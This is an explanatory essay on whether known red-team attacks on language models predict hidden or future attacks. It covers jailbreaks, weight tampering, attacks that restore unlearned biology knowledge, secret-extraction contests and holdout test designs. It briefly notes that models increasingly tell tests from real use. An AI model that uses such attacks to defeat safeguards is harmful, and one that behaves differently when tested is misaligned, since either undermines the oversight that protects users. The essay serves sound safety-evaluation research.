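# Whether the success of one red-team attack predicts the success of attacks hidden from the defender

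## What does it mean for one attack to predict another?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. The vocabulary comes from computer security. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a red team as an authorised group that imitates an adversary, and a blue team as the group that defends against it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have adopted both terms. Their red teams try to make a model do something its developer wants to prevent, such as explaining how to build a weapon, and their blue teams build the safeguards. In some experiments, the blue team instead uses the attacks it knows to try to predict how well the safeguards will hold against attacks it has never seen.

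Ordinary safety testing involves the same kind of prediction, whether or not anyone states it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes how, before a release, a developer assembles a set of hostile prompts, scores the model's answers for harmfulness, compares the scores with those of earlier versions or with a threshold, and publishes the outcome as evidence that the model is safe enough to deploy. Users will then try attacks that the developer left out, and some that nobody had invented at the time of the test.

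An evaluator cannot try every possible attack. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour that an evaluator finds is therefore only a lower bound on the worst that the model can produce. If the best of five attacks succeeds on 30% of attempts, the evaluator knows that the strongest possible attack succeeds at least that often, but a sixth attack might succeed on 5% or on 95%.

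The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes a similar point about kinds of harm: a red team's failure to find a category of risk does not mean that the risk is unlikely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. That is a separate problem from the one discussed here, which arises because no evaluator has every existing attack, and it would remain even if one did.

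### Attacks, safeguards and success rates

The most familiar attack on a language model is the jailbreak, which NIST (2025) defines as an attack in which the model's own user tries to get round the restrictions on its outputs through the prompt. Jailbreaks are input-space attacks, meaning that the attacker changes only the text given to the model. Some are devised by people, some use a second language model to rewrite a request until it works, and some use an automated search to find strings of text that make the model more likely to comply.

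In a model tampering attack, the attacker alters the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, or its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes as it processes a prompt. The most common way to alter weights is fine-tuning, a short period of further training. Even fine-tuning on entirely harmless text, called benign fine-tuning, can weaken safeguards.

An input-space attack requires only the ability to send queries, while tampering requires what NIST calls model control. Outsiders get that control when a developer publishes the weights or offers fine-tuning as a service. A developer that does neither can still tamper with its own copy, so tampering matters even for models that customers reach only through a chat window. Che and colleagues borrow the reason for such tests from safety engineering, where a building must bear several times its expected load.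 If a model withstands attacks stronger than any its users can mount, perhaps it will also withstand the users' attacks.

The experiments repeatedly use two kinds of safeguard, which differ in what counts as a successful attack. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so an attack succeeds when the model complies. Unlearning aims to remove a body of knowledge while leaving the model's other abilities intact, so an attack succeeds when it restores that knowledge. Researchers measure this with tests such as WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on biology with both peaceful and dangerous uses. In the experiments of Che and colleagues, the untreated model answered 70% of the questions correctly, and one unlearning method reduced that to 26%. The success of an attack on that model is the number of percentage points by which it raises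 the score above 26%.

The standard measure for refusal, and for most red teaming, is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as producing the unwanted behaviour. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported this rate. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for refusal phrases, or another language model. The choice of judge can change the rate, as can the number of tries per request.

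Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the success rate on a limited list of harmful requests as an estimate of how probable success is over the whole range of requests that an attacker might make. They contrast this with red teaming as an "existence proof", where one successful prompt is enough to show that a weakness exists. A team can find weaknesses without measuring rates, but it needs rates to say anything about attacks it has not run.

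### Four claims that share a word

Suppose an evaluator has several models and can run attack A on them, but cannot run attack B because someone is hiding it or because it does not exist yet. When researchers write that A predicts B, they may mean any of four things, and evidence for one may provide no support for another.

Saying that attack A predicts attack B may mean that their success rates correlate across models, so that B tends to do well where A does. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely the pairs of scores lie along a straight line. A value of 1 means that every pair falls exactly on a rising line, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relation. The coefficient doesn't measure the line's height or steepness. Someone who knew the line could estimate B's success rate from A's, but finding the line requires running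 B on some of the models, which nobody has done if B is truly unknown.

A weaker claim is that the models rank in the same order of resistance to A as to B, even if the gaps between their scores differ. Rank correlation measures this by replacing each score with its position in the list and correlating the positions. A developer needs only agreement in rank to choose the better of two safeguards, but that agreement doesn't show whether the better one is good enough.

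Attack A can also predict attack B by serving as a conservative estimate, which means that A succeeds at least as often as B on each model. The engineering analogy relies on this claim, and a safety threshold requires it, because if A's success rate stays below the threshold then so does B's. The two rates don't have to be correlated. The condition is also easy to meet with a useless attack. One that broke every model on every attempt would be a conservative estimate of all other attacks, but the evaluator would learn nothing from it about any particular model.

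The last meaning is that a prompt which broke one model also breaks another. NIST calls an attack transferable if it affects models beyond the one on which the attacker found it. Studies of transfer try the same attack on different models, whereas the other claims concern different attacks on the same models. A prompt that carries over from a freely downloadable model to a commercial one exposes a weakness in the commercial model, but it does not show how that model would fare against a different method.

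### Five invented models

One of these claims can be true while another is false, as the made-up numbers in the table illustrate. The table gives success rates in per cent for five imaginary models, V to Z, in three situations.

| Situation | Attack | V | W | X | Y | Z | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
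| | B | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | | |
| Flat | A | 78 | 82 | 80 | 81 | 79 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | B | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | | |
| Outlier | A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 0.73 | 1 |
| | B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 90 | | |

In the parallel situation, both correlations are perfect, but A's success rate is 30 points lower than B's for every model. A developer who releases any model on which A succeeds in 10% of attempts or fewer would release V, and the hidden attack, B, would then succeed against it in 40% of attempts.

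The flat situation is the reverse. A averages 80 and B averages 30, so the models' distances from the average are −2, 2, 0, 1 and −1 for A, and −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 for B. Multiplying them pair by pair gives 40, −20, 0, 10 and −20, which add up to 10. Dividing by 100, the largest value this sum could have reached with distances of these sizes, gives a coefficient of 0.1. By the usual standard, A hardly predicts B at all. Yet A is at least 29 points above B on every model, so an evaluator who relied on A would never find that B succeeded more often than she expected. She just couldn't use A to choose between the models, because A ranks Z as the second most resistant of the five, while Z is the weakest under B.

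In the outlier situation, the models still rank in the same order under both attacks, and the Pearson correlation is respectable. A's success rate is a safe upper estimate of the hidden attack's on four of the models, but it is 40 points too low on Z, the model where an error matters most. A report that a known attack matched or exceeded a hidden one "on most models" is therefore incomplete without the results for the rest.

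A correlation also depends on which models are included. If we add a sixth model with no safeguards to the flat situation, and both attacks succeed on it every time, the Pearson correlation rises from 0.1 to 0.89 and the rank correlation from 0.1 to 0.49, although nothing has changed for the five models with safeguards. With so few models, attacks can also seem related by chance. Two unrelated attacks would put five models in exactly the same order once in 120 trials on average, and in nearly the same order more often.

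Che and colleagues make both the correlation claim and the conservative-estimate claim, but largely for different attacks. They report correlations for benign fine-tuning and several milder kinds of tampering, and upper estimates for fine-tuning meant to restore the suppressed ability. Summarizing both findings as "tampering predicts jailbreaks" would attribute to each attack a property that they showed mainly for another.

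### Where the idea of predictive validity comes from

Psychologists faced the same problem with tests for people. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what a publisher should investigate before selling a psychological test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out the resulting terms. In one type of study, the investigator gives people a test, obtains an independent measure of what he cares about, called the criterion, and correlates the two. He is studying predictive validity if he obtains the criterion some time after the test, and concurrent validity if he obtains both at about the same time. The paper gives the example of an employer who doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but uses a block test because the score may predict something he does care about.

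A known attack corresponds to the block test, and the hidden attack corresponds to performance on the job. An evaluator may fine-tune her model even if she is sure that no customer ever will, because the result may predict what customers will manage with prompts. Cronbach and Meehl add that a validity coefficient needs to be accompanied by a statement of the experimental and sampling conditions, and the sixth model above illustrates why.

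Cronbach and Meehl also warn that the criterion is sometimes no better than the test. Suppose a psychologist counts the dots in a patient's copy of a drawing as a sign of rigidity and checks the count against a psychiatrist's rating. Suppose also that the psychiatrist called one patient rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Both behaviors are small samples of the same trait. If four tests and the psychiatrist all agree to some extent, Cronbach and Meehl conclude only that all five assess some common factor. A hidden attack is likewise one sample of the attacks people might make, so a known attack that predicts it well may still fail to predict the next one.

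How well one attack predicts others depends on whether their success shares a common factor. If models differed only in their general resistance to misuse, any decent attack would measure that resistance and so predict the results of the rest. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked for such a trait in the answers of 81 models to 398 items from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. They fitted statistical models to part of the data and tried to predict the remainder. The best version with a single trait had a prediction error of 0.322 on their scale, where lower is better. A version with separate traits for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text had an error of 0.258.

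Two language models with the same total can therefore be weak against different types of request. The finding does not cover types of attack, and a quarter of the items ask for copyrighted text, which a model might well handle differently from a request for a weapon. It is still evidence against assuming that resistance is a single trait.

The criterion must also be independent of the test, so researchers hold attacks out. A held-out attack is one that nobody used to build the safeguard or to choose and fit the predictor. If the blue team had trained its model against B, or had tried twenty predictors and kept the one that happened to correlate best with B, a high correlation would show little more than how well the team had fitted B.

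In their timing, most of these experiments are studies of concurrent validity, since the researchers run the known attack and the held-out one on the same finished models at about the same time. Secrecy substitutes for the delay in the employer's case, because the blue team knows as little about a hidden attack as it would about a future one. The substitute is imperfect because an attack hidden today comes from today's methods, while one developed two years from now may use a weakness that no current method exploits. Che and colleagues acknowledge that, by definition, they do not have unforeseen attacks to test. They used published input-space attacks as a proxy and, for a stricter test, added an attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that most of their team could not see.

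## How are attacks kept hidden from the defending team?

The organiser of a test can hide an attack from the people who train the defence, from the people who choose the predictor, or from both. The two kinds of secrecy test different things, but when one team does both jobs, it is easy to call an attack "held out" without saying from whom.

If a developer trains a model without using attack B and B then fails, the developer has some evidence that the defence works beyond the attacks used to build it. To test an evaluator's claim that the success of attack A predicts the success of B, the organiser also has to keep B from the evaluator until she has chosen A.

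If B is hidden only from the evaluator, the developer may have trained against it. In that case B will probably do unusually badly, and a forecast based on A will be too high. The error would come from the developer's training, so it would be weak evidence about how well A predicts attacks that nobody has trained against.

The experiment of Che and colleagues shows the difference between keeping an attack out of a defence's training and keeping it secret from the researchers. They trained 64 of their 65 unlearned models themselves, without using the five published input-space attacks, so the defences had never been exposed to those attacks. But the researchers knew the attacks and had seen the results when they reported which kinds of tampering were good predictors. Only the UK AI Security Institute's attack was also unknown to the blue team. For their jailbreak experiments, they used nine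 existing models, whose earlier training had already determined which attacks they had been exposed to.

Hiding an attack from the developer is separate from limiting what the attacker knows about the defence. An organiser can keep an attack secret from the developer while giving the attacker full access to the model's weights, or can keep each side ignorant of the other. Secrecy alone does not make a test hard, because a secret attack designed without knowledge of the defence may well be weaker than a well-known attack tuned against it.

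The table lists five designs, roughly in order of how much they conceal.

| Design | What the defence's trainers don't know | What the predictor's choosers don't know | How information can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published attack left out of training | Nothing, but they agree not to use it | Usually nothing | Trainers have read about the attack and may prepare for it |
| New prompts for a known attack | The exact prompts | The exact prompts, if they stay private | Old and new prompts share patterns |
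| Contest with frozen defences | What the attackers will try | The same, if they record a forecast before the attacks begin | Defenders guess the attacks, or also compete as attackers |
| Private, renewable prompt set | The prompts, and sometimes the choice of attacks | The same | Developers receive the prompts during testing, and learn from repeated scores |
| Undisclosed attack run by an outside body | The method and the prompts | The same, if they are outside the red team | Shared staff, records of queries, published results |

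The order does not show how new the attacks are. A private set may contain only familiar jailbreaks, and an open contest may produce a new method.

### Unforeseen attacks on image classifiers

Before chatbots were common, researchers were already leaving attacks out of training in their work on image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "dog" to a picture. An attacker can make a classifier give the wrong label by changing the pixels slightly. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway.

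Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) objected in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* that researchers mostly tested a defence with the same attack they had used to train it. Real attackers change their methods. Online advertisers, for example, alter the pixels of their ads to defeat ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. The paper defines an unforeseen attack as one "unknown to the defense designer" and proposes six attacks for testing only, including simulated fog, simulated snow and image warping.

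The most common attack in the field limits how far any single pixel may change. Kang and colleagues trained a series of models against it, allowing larger changes each time, and scored each model on that attack and on the six others. A score of 100 on an attack means the model did as well as the best models trained specifically against that attack.

| Size of change allowed in training | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
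|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the known attack | 46.4 | 59.8 | 72.1 | 82.6 | 89.1 | 88.1 |
| Average score on six held-out attacks | 30.7 | 36.9 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 37.5 | 31.8 |

The Pearson correlation between scores on the known attack and scores on the held-out attacks is almost exactly 1 across the first three models, but only 0.34 across all six. The known-attack score predicted the held-out score very well until the training became too specialised, after which the known-attack score kept rising while the held-out score fell. A developer who looked only at the known attack would have chosen the model trained at size 16, although the model trained at size 4 did better against the held-out attacks.

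An enlarged version under the same title, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. Eight form the core test, and developers may use the other eleven to adjust their defences. The rules deliberately favour attackers. Defenders may not use the core attacks, while attackers have full access to the model and can compute which changes will harm its performance most. The same imbalance would arise if someone stole a model and then invented a new way to attack it.

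The main measure is the share of images that a model still labels correctly, averaged over the eight core unforeseen attacks. A network with no special training scored 1.6%. The same network trained against the common pixel attack scored 38.9% on that attack but 10.0% on the unforeseen ones. When it was trained instead against an attack that limits the total change to the image, it scored lower on the common attack (34.1%) but higher on the unforeseen ones (13.9%).

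Kaufmann and colleagues also tested a larger, more modern network with no adversarial training. Its accuracy was 0% under the common attack and 19.2% under the unforeseen ones. Ranking the two networks by the common attack alone would put the adversarially trained one first, even though it did worse under the unforeseen attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues found that the two kinds of robustness were correlated across their models, but exceptions like this one led them to treat the two as distinct.

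These attacks stay unforeseen only if developers cooperate, because the researchers published the code and Kang and colleagues could only advise against training on the six test attacks. Even a developer who follows this advice may, after seeing pictures of the simulated snow, favour a defence that happens to suit it.

### A contest with frozen defences

An organiser can avoid this problem by freezing the defences before the attackers start. The attacks don't exist yet, so nobody has to keep them secret. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, a forecast made at that point would strictly be a study of predictive validity, because time would pass between the test and the criterion.

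*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando et al., 2024) describes a contest of this kind, held at a conference on machine-learning security. The organisers put a secret six-character string into the instructions that a model receives before it talks to a user. Defending teams wrote further instructions and filters to stop the model from revealing the string. Because a model can keep the string secret by refusing every request, the organisers rejected defences that made it useless for ordinary questions. Teams submitted 72 defences, of which 44 were accepted.

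The attack phase began only after the defence phase had closed. Attackers could send messages but had no description of the defences. They could first practise without limit on copies with random secrets. They then had to extract the real secret in scored conversations, where each extra attempt lost them points. A total of 163 teams registered, and the attackers produced 137,063 conversations.

The attackers broke all 44 defences at least once, but only 5,461 conversations, or 4%, ended with a correct guess of the secret. A forecast of 4% would therefore be right about the share of conversations that succeed but completely wrong about the share of defences that are ever broken. A developer protecting a single valuable secret would care more about whether anyone succeeds than about the average attempt. The average also includes a lot of practice, and 30 of the 65 teams that tried never extracted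 anything.

Attackers and defenders were less separate than the timetable suggests, because teams could play both roles. Two of the three teams with winning defences were also among the three winning attackers. Participants often assumed, correctly according to Debenedetti and colleagues, that their rivals would build defences like their own. The organisers initially hid the defences, but the most successful attackers worked out during practice how particular ones operated, since a filter's effect on the answers gave clues about its design.

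It is uncertain how far the results apply to other safeguards, because recovering a short string is an unusual task and many of the attacks and defences were specific to it. The format is easier to reuse. To test a prediction with it, an evaluator would run a known attack on every frozen defence and record her forecast before the attack phase opened.

### New prompts from old attacks

Contests are slow to organise, and their results go out of date as models change. An easier option is to keep the attack methods and replace the prompts. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) automated this. They started from 200 harmful requests in HarmBench and ran published jailbreak methods against four small, freely available "development models" to produce a large pool of candidate prompts. A program then counted how many of the four models each prompt had broken and, in the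 simplest version, kept the 500 prompts with the highest counts.

Zhang and colleagues tested the result on models that they had not used to construct it. The 500 selected prompts succeeded in 81.8% of attempts, averaged over ten such models, compared with 53.1% for a random selection from the same pool and 18.4% for the original HarmBench requests. In another test, ten of 13 held-out models were easier to break than the average development model, even though the program had picked the prompts for breaking the development models. They point out that one of the four development models, an early Llama 2 model, refuses unusually often, which lowers the average success rate.

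They also write that attacks on every held-out model succeeded in more than 60% of attempts. But one of their tables lists a success rate of only 7.0% for a held-out version of Llama 3, apparently one hardened against jailbreaks by a technique called representation rerouting. Prompts that break several ordinary models seem to break most others, but this success predicts little about a model with a special defence, which is the kind of model an evaluator of defences cares about.

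Anyone can renew the test set by running the program again. Zhang and colleagues built a new set that excluded all the old prompts, and it ranked ten models in nearly the same order. The two rankings disagreed on four of the 45 possible pairs of models, a Kendall rank correlation of 0.822. A developer who had memorised the first set would therefore gain little on the second, and the evaluator could still compare the results.

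The design leaves the models and, after renewal, the particular prompts out of the construction, but the attack methods stay the same. The high success rates support the claim that a successful prompt transfers to other models, and the ranking is stable across two samples from the same methods. Neither result shows how a model will do against a new method. The selection also favours prompts that work, so 81.8% does not estimate how often a typical jailbreak succeeds.

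### Private prompts and undisclosed attacks

Developers may train on public prompts, either deliberately or because the text turns up in data collected from the web. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety test from MLCommons, an industry consortium, that keeps most of its prompts private. MLCommons drew 12,000 practice prompts for developers and 12,000 official prompts for scoring at random from one pool, then published a tenth of the practice set. It also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. If a model does much better on official prompts that have been in use for a while than on fresh reserve prompts, it has probably been fitted to the old ones.

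Random selection makes the comparison between the two sets fair, but it also means the official set contains the same kinds of request as the practice set. The test can catch a developer who memorised answers, but it was not designed to find weaknesses against unfamiliar attacks. The users its prompts imitate also do not include an expert who keeps changing a prompt until it works.

In a companion test, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, with and without eleven jailbreak attacks. The attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. MLCommons does not disclose which attacks it used, partly to stop developers from fitting their models to the test and partly to avoid helping real attackers.

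The attacks come from published research, reports by practitioners and community submissions, so a developer who had studied the literature would probably have seen most of them. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including errors by the automated judge and models rejecting anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. If the models do this, their good scores depend on the attacks looking familiar and could disappear with an unfamiliar attack.

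An undisclosed attack, such as the one from the UK AI Security Institute, avoids this difficulty if its method is unfamiliar. Che and colleagues used a second proprietary attack, from the company Haize Labs, in their jailbreak experiments. They describe a split into red and blue authors only for the Institute's attack, and one author worked at Haize Labs. Even when a company keeps an attack unpublished, some of the people who chose the predictors may have known about it.

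Running a secret test on a commercial model reveals the test to the developer, because the prompts arrive on the developer's servers as readable text. Developers can promise not to keep the prompts, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that evaluators then have to trust that promise, and that prompts may accidentally end up in later training. Evaluators could avoid the problem by running the model on their own machines, but developers rarely hand over weights that were so expensive to produce.

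Trask and colleagues tried a secure enclave, a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory. The chip first issues a signed fingerprint of the software on the machine, and the developer and evaluator check that it matches the software they agreed on. The developer then uploads the model, and the evaluator uploads the prompts. Code runs only if both have approved it. The evaluator receives the overall scores, and the machine is then shut down. In the pilot, the researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private AILuminate prompts without showing Google the prompts or the evaluators the model.

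The method still requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, and trusting the computer's owner not to conspire with the manufacturer. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service that ran the test, so the evaluators' protection depended heavily on the chip makers. The pilot used a fixed list of prompts. Evaluators can also upload hidden code, so an enclave could in principle run an attack that adapts to the model's answers, but that would be a harder test of the system than the one Trask and colleagues ran.

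### The price of secrecy

Keeping an attack secret gives the best protection against overfitting, but it also makes the results the hardest to criticise, because outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. If the attack fails, they cannot tell whether the defence was strong or the attack was badly made. If another attack's success closely predicts the secret attack's success, they cannot check whether the two attacks are nearly identical, which would make the match unremarkable.

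One compromise is controlled access. MLCommons shares the evidence from its jailbreak test only with authorised auditors and trusted researchers, who can look for mistakes without making the attacks public. This helps if the auditors are independent and free to report what they find. Everyone else still can't run the experiment and has to trust the auditors, but that is better than having to trust the original team.

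A red team can also commit to its attacks before the test by publishing only a hash of the attack files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. When the team later releases the files, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the team didn't substitute a different attack after seeing the results. The blue team can commit to its forecast in the same way. Trask and colleagues' enclave relies on hashes to show which software is running. A hash cannot prove that an attack is strong or that nobody on the blue team had seen the files.

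One secret attack is a sample of one, however much auditing is done. Testing it on 65 models instead of ten gives a better picture of that attack but no information about others. Suppose hidden attacks were drawn at random from all those that people might use, and a predictor worked for the single one drawn. At 95% confidence, the evaluator could conclude only that the predictor works for at least 5% of attacks. If it worked for eight out of eight, that lower bound would rise to 69%. Real attacks are not random draws, and those from one laboratory probably resemble each other, so even these figures overstate the strength of the evidence.

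Che and colleagues used two proprietary attacks, but they ran one on the unlearned models and the other on the refusal-trained models, so each type of model faced only one. Kaufmann and colleagues used eight test attacks, but could use that many only because they did not keep them secret. Several laboratories could each contribute one hidden attack to a shared test, which would provide both variety and secrecy but cost more.

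Repeated use also makes a secret attack a less reliable test, even if no prompt leaks. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which a leading developer tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and then published the best score. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would typically score about two standard errors above the average. A developer allowed to submit many versions to a secret attack can likewise report the best score without learning anything about how the attack works. An enclave does not prevent this, because it is meant to release the scores and nothing else. The organiser has to limit the number of submissions or change the attack.

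Once an attack has served its purpose, its owner can publish it. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), for instance, describes a new automated attack on models that outsiders can only query. Developers can now prepare for this attack, so in tests of future models it is no longer hidden, and at best someone will have agreed to leave it out of training. It can still serve as a hidden attack on models finished before the paper appeared, provided their developers did not hear of it early. Che and colleagues released 64 of their models, so outsiders can try the same predictors on them against attacks that did not exist when those models were trained, although they cannot repeat the test with the Institute's attack.

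## How well do published attacks predict one another?

If the success of a published attack does not predict the success of other published attacks, it is unlikely to predict the success of secret ones. Che and colleagues therefore first compared published attacks with one another on their 65 unlearned models.

All 65 models are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta released for anyone to download. The researchers used eight unlearning methods, each time training the model on 1,600 extracts about hazardous biology to make it forget that material, and on up to 1,600 Wikipedia extracts to help it keep its other abilities. They saved eight checkpoints at even intervals during each training run, giving 64 models. The inventors of one of the methods had already published the 65th.

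They then ran eleven attacks on every model, five in input space and six that tamper with the model.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided search (two attacks) | The prompt | The weights of this model or a similar one |
| Search guided by how probable the text is | The prompt | The model's word probabilities |
| Search by a second language model | The prompt | The model's answers |
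| Hand-written prompt | The prompt | Permission to send queries |
| Embedding attack | The numbers that represent the prompt's tokens | Control of the model |
| Latent attack | The activations at an inner layer | Control of the model |
| Pruning | The least important weights, which are removed | Control of the model |
| Benign fine-tuning | The weights, by training on general text | Control of the model, or a fine-tuning service |
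| Adversarial fine-tuning (two attacks) | The weights, by training on biology papers | Control of the model, or a fine-tuning service |

One of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks adjusts all the model's weights, while the other, called LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

The measure of success is again the rise in WMDP-Bio accuracy, and each attack had to apply the same modification to every question. Otherwise the attacker could push the model towards the right answer to each question, which would raise the score even if the model knew no biology. This rule probably weakened some of the input-space attacks. For example, the attack that uses a second language model normally rewrites each prompt separately, and the researchers had to adapt it to produce one text for all of them. They also dropped two other kinds of input-space attack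 because they consistently failed in trials, so the remaining five are not a random sample of the prompts people might try.

### The unlearning score

A model can do badly on a biology test because it has forgotten biology or because it can no longer do anything well. To distinguish the two, Che and colleagues calculated an unlearning score for each model:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy − fall in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − accuracy of random guessing)

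General ability is a weighted average of scores on three tests. Two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and AGIEval, count for a quarter each. MT-Bench counts for half because it requires longer answers, which also show whether the model can still write fluently. The original model scores 0, and a score of 1 means that the model does no better than guessing on hazardous biology and has lost no general ability.

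The best result came from representation rerouting, a method that diverts the model's activations when it processes hazardous text. It reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26, a fall of 0.44. General ability was 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.6525 before unlearning and 0.25 × 0.61 + 0.25 × 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.6425 afterwards, a fall of 0.01. The score is the fall in accuracy minus the fall in general ability, divided by the gap between the original accuracy and the 0.25 expected from random guessing on four-option questions. That gives (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ (0.70 − 0.25), or about 0.96.

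Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy almost as much, by 0.42. But general ability fell by 0.38, from 0.6525 to 0.2725, mostly because the model could barely write fluent text. TAR's score is therefore only (0.42 − 0.38) ÷ 0.45, or 0.09.

The next table gives the highest-scoring checkpoint of each method. Each rise is the number of percentage points that the most successful attack of its kind added to accuracy.

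| Method | How it works | Accuracy after unlearning (%) | Rise, best input-space attack | Rise, best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Increases errors on hazardous text but not on other text | 25 | 2 | 42 | 0.17 |
| RMU | Disturbs activations on hazardous text | 26 | 8 | 31 | 0.84 |
| RMU + LAT | Does the same while attacking the activations | 32 | 7 | 32 | 0.73 |
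| RepNoise | Makes activations on hazardous text resemble noise | 29 | 1 | 36 | 0.78 |
| ELM | Trains the model to write as if it did not know the subject | 24 | 14 | 47 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | Diverts activations on hazardous text | 26 | 2 | 40 | 0.96 |
| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks | 28 | 1 | 8 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | Suppresses activation patterns that hazardous text depends on | 31 | 1 | 33 | 0.85 |

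The researchers used the score to weight each model when they compared attacks. The best representation rerouting model counts more than ten times as much as the best TAR model. This is sensible because TAR's resistance to attack matters little if the model is useless. The weighting also reduces the influence of early checkpoints, from which the method had not yet removed much.

### Eleven attacks and three components

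To see how much the attacks' results overlapped, Che and colleagues put them in a table with a row for each of 65 models and a column for each of 11 attacks. They subtracted each column's average from its entries, so a positive number means the attack worked better on that model than it did on average. Then they multiplied each row by the square root of the model's unlearning score. The analysis that followed squares the values to measure variation, so using the square root makes each model's influence proportional to its score.

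That analysis, principal component analysis, treats each model as a point in 11-dimensional space, with one dimension for each attack. It finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread, and so on. If one attack were always twice as successful as another, plotting the models by their results on those two attacks would give a straight line, and one component would account for all the variation in both. If all 11 attacks were unrelated and varied equally, each component would account for about 9% of the variation, and three of them for 27%.

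Three components accounted for 89% of the variance. Che and colleagues conclude that resistance to attack has only a few dimensions, and that different attacks work through related mechanisms. They connect this to earlier work by Wei and colleagues, which they report found that vulnerability to pruning and to small changes in the weights are both related to how brittle a model's safety training is.

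However, 27% is probably too low a baseline. The researchers describe centring the columns but not rescaling them, which gives more weight to attacks whose success varies widely. Across the eight models in the table above, the rise from the best tampering attack has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the rise from the best input-space attack about 4.4. If the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks had a standard deviation of 11 points, the other nine had one of 4.4, and no attack was related to any other, three components would still account for about 62% of the variation. The 89% result is well above that, but less striking than it appears against a baseline of 27%.

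The correlations between pairs of attacks are easier to interpret because they do not depend on the size of the variation. The five input-space attacks correlate with one another at 0.78 to 0.97. Even if every pair correlated at only 0.78, a single component would account for 82% of the variation in the five attacks after rescaling. An evaluator who has run one of these attacks on these models can therefore make a good guess about the others. She would learn little more about how the models rank by running all five than by running one or two.

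Tampering attacks have weaker and more varied correlations, both with input-space attacks and with one another. The first principal component mainly separates the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from the other nine. The researchers also used hierarchical clustering, which starts with each attack in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. Attacks that work in similar ways tended to merge early, but the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks were less similar to each other than input-space attacks were to attacks on the activations.

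Pruning and benign fine-tuning were grouped with the input-space attacks that do not use gradients, although they change the model's weights and those attacks change only the prompt. A possible reason is that neither pruning nor benign fine-tuning precisely targets the missing knowledge. Removing some weights or training on Wikipedia disturbs the model in a general way. If that is enough to bring the knowledge back, the unlearning was shallow, and a cleverly worded prompt may also get past it. Training on biology papers restores knowledge of biology much more directly, so it can succeed even on models that resist every prompt.

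Che and colleagues use the milder kinds of tampering as predictors. The success of embedding attacks, latent attacks, pruning and benign fine-tuning tended to correlate positively with the success of input-space attacks. The p-values were close to zero, but the researchers do not treat them as formal tests because the 65 models are not independent.

### Shared weaknesses or stages of training?

The lack of independence could affect the correlations themselves. Eight models in each group are snapshots of the same training run, which the researchers tuned so that unlearning would progress gradually between checkpoints. Early in training, there is little missing knowledge for any attack to restore, while later there is more, though the model may also have become harder to attack. The success of all the attacks could therefore change together as training proceeds, even if they exploit different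 weaknesses.

Suppose two unlearning methods each remove knowledge in eight equal steps. Against the first method, attack A restores 10% of whatever is missing and attack B restores 15%. Against the second method, the figures are reversed. At every step, the method more resistant to A is less resistant to B, so a developer who used A to choose the method more resistant to B would always choose wrongly. But across all 16 checkpoints, the success rates of A and B have a Pearson correlation of 0.67, because both attacks restore more when more is missing.

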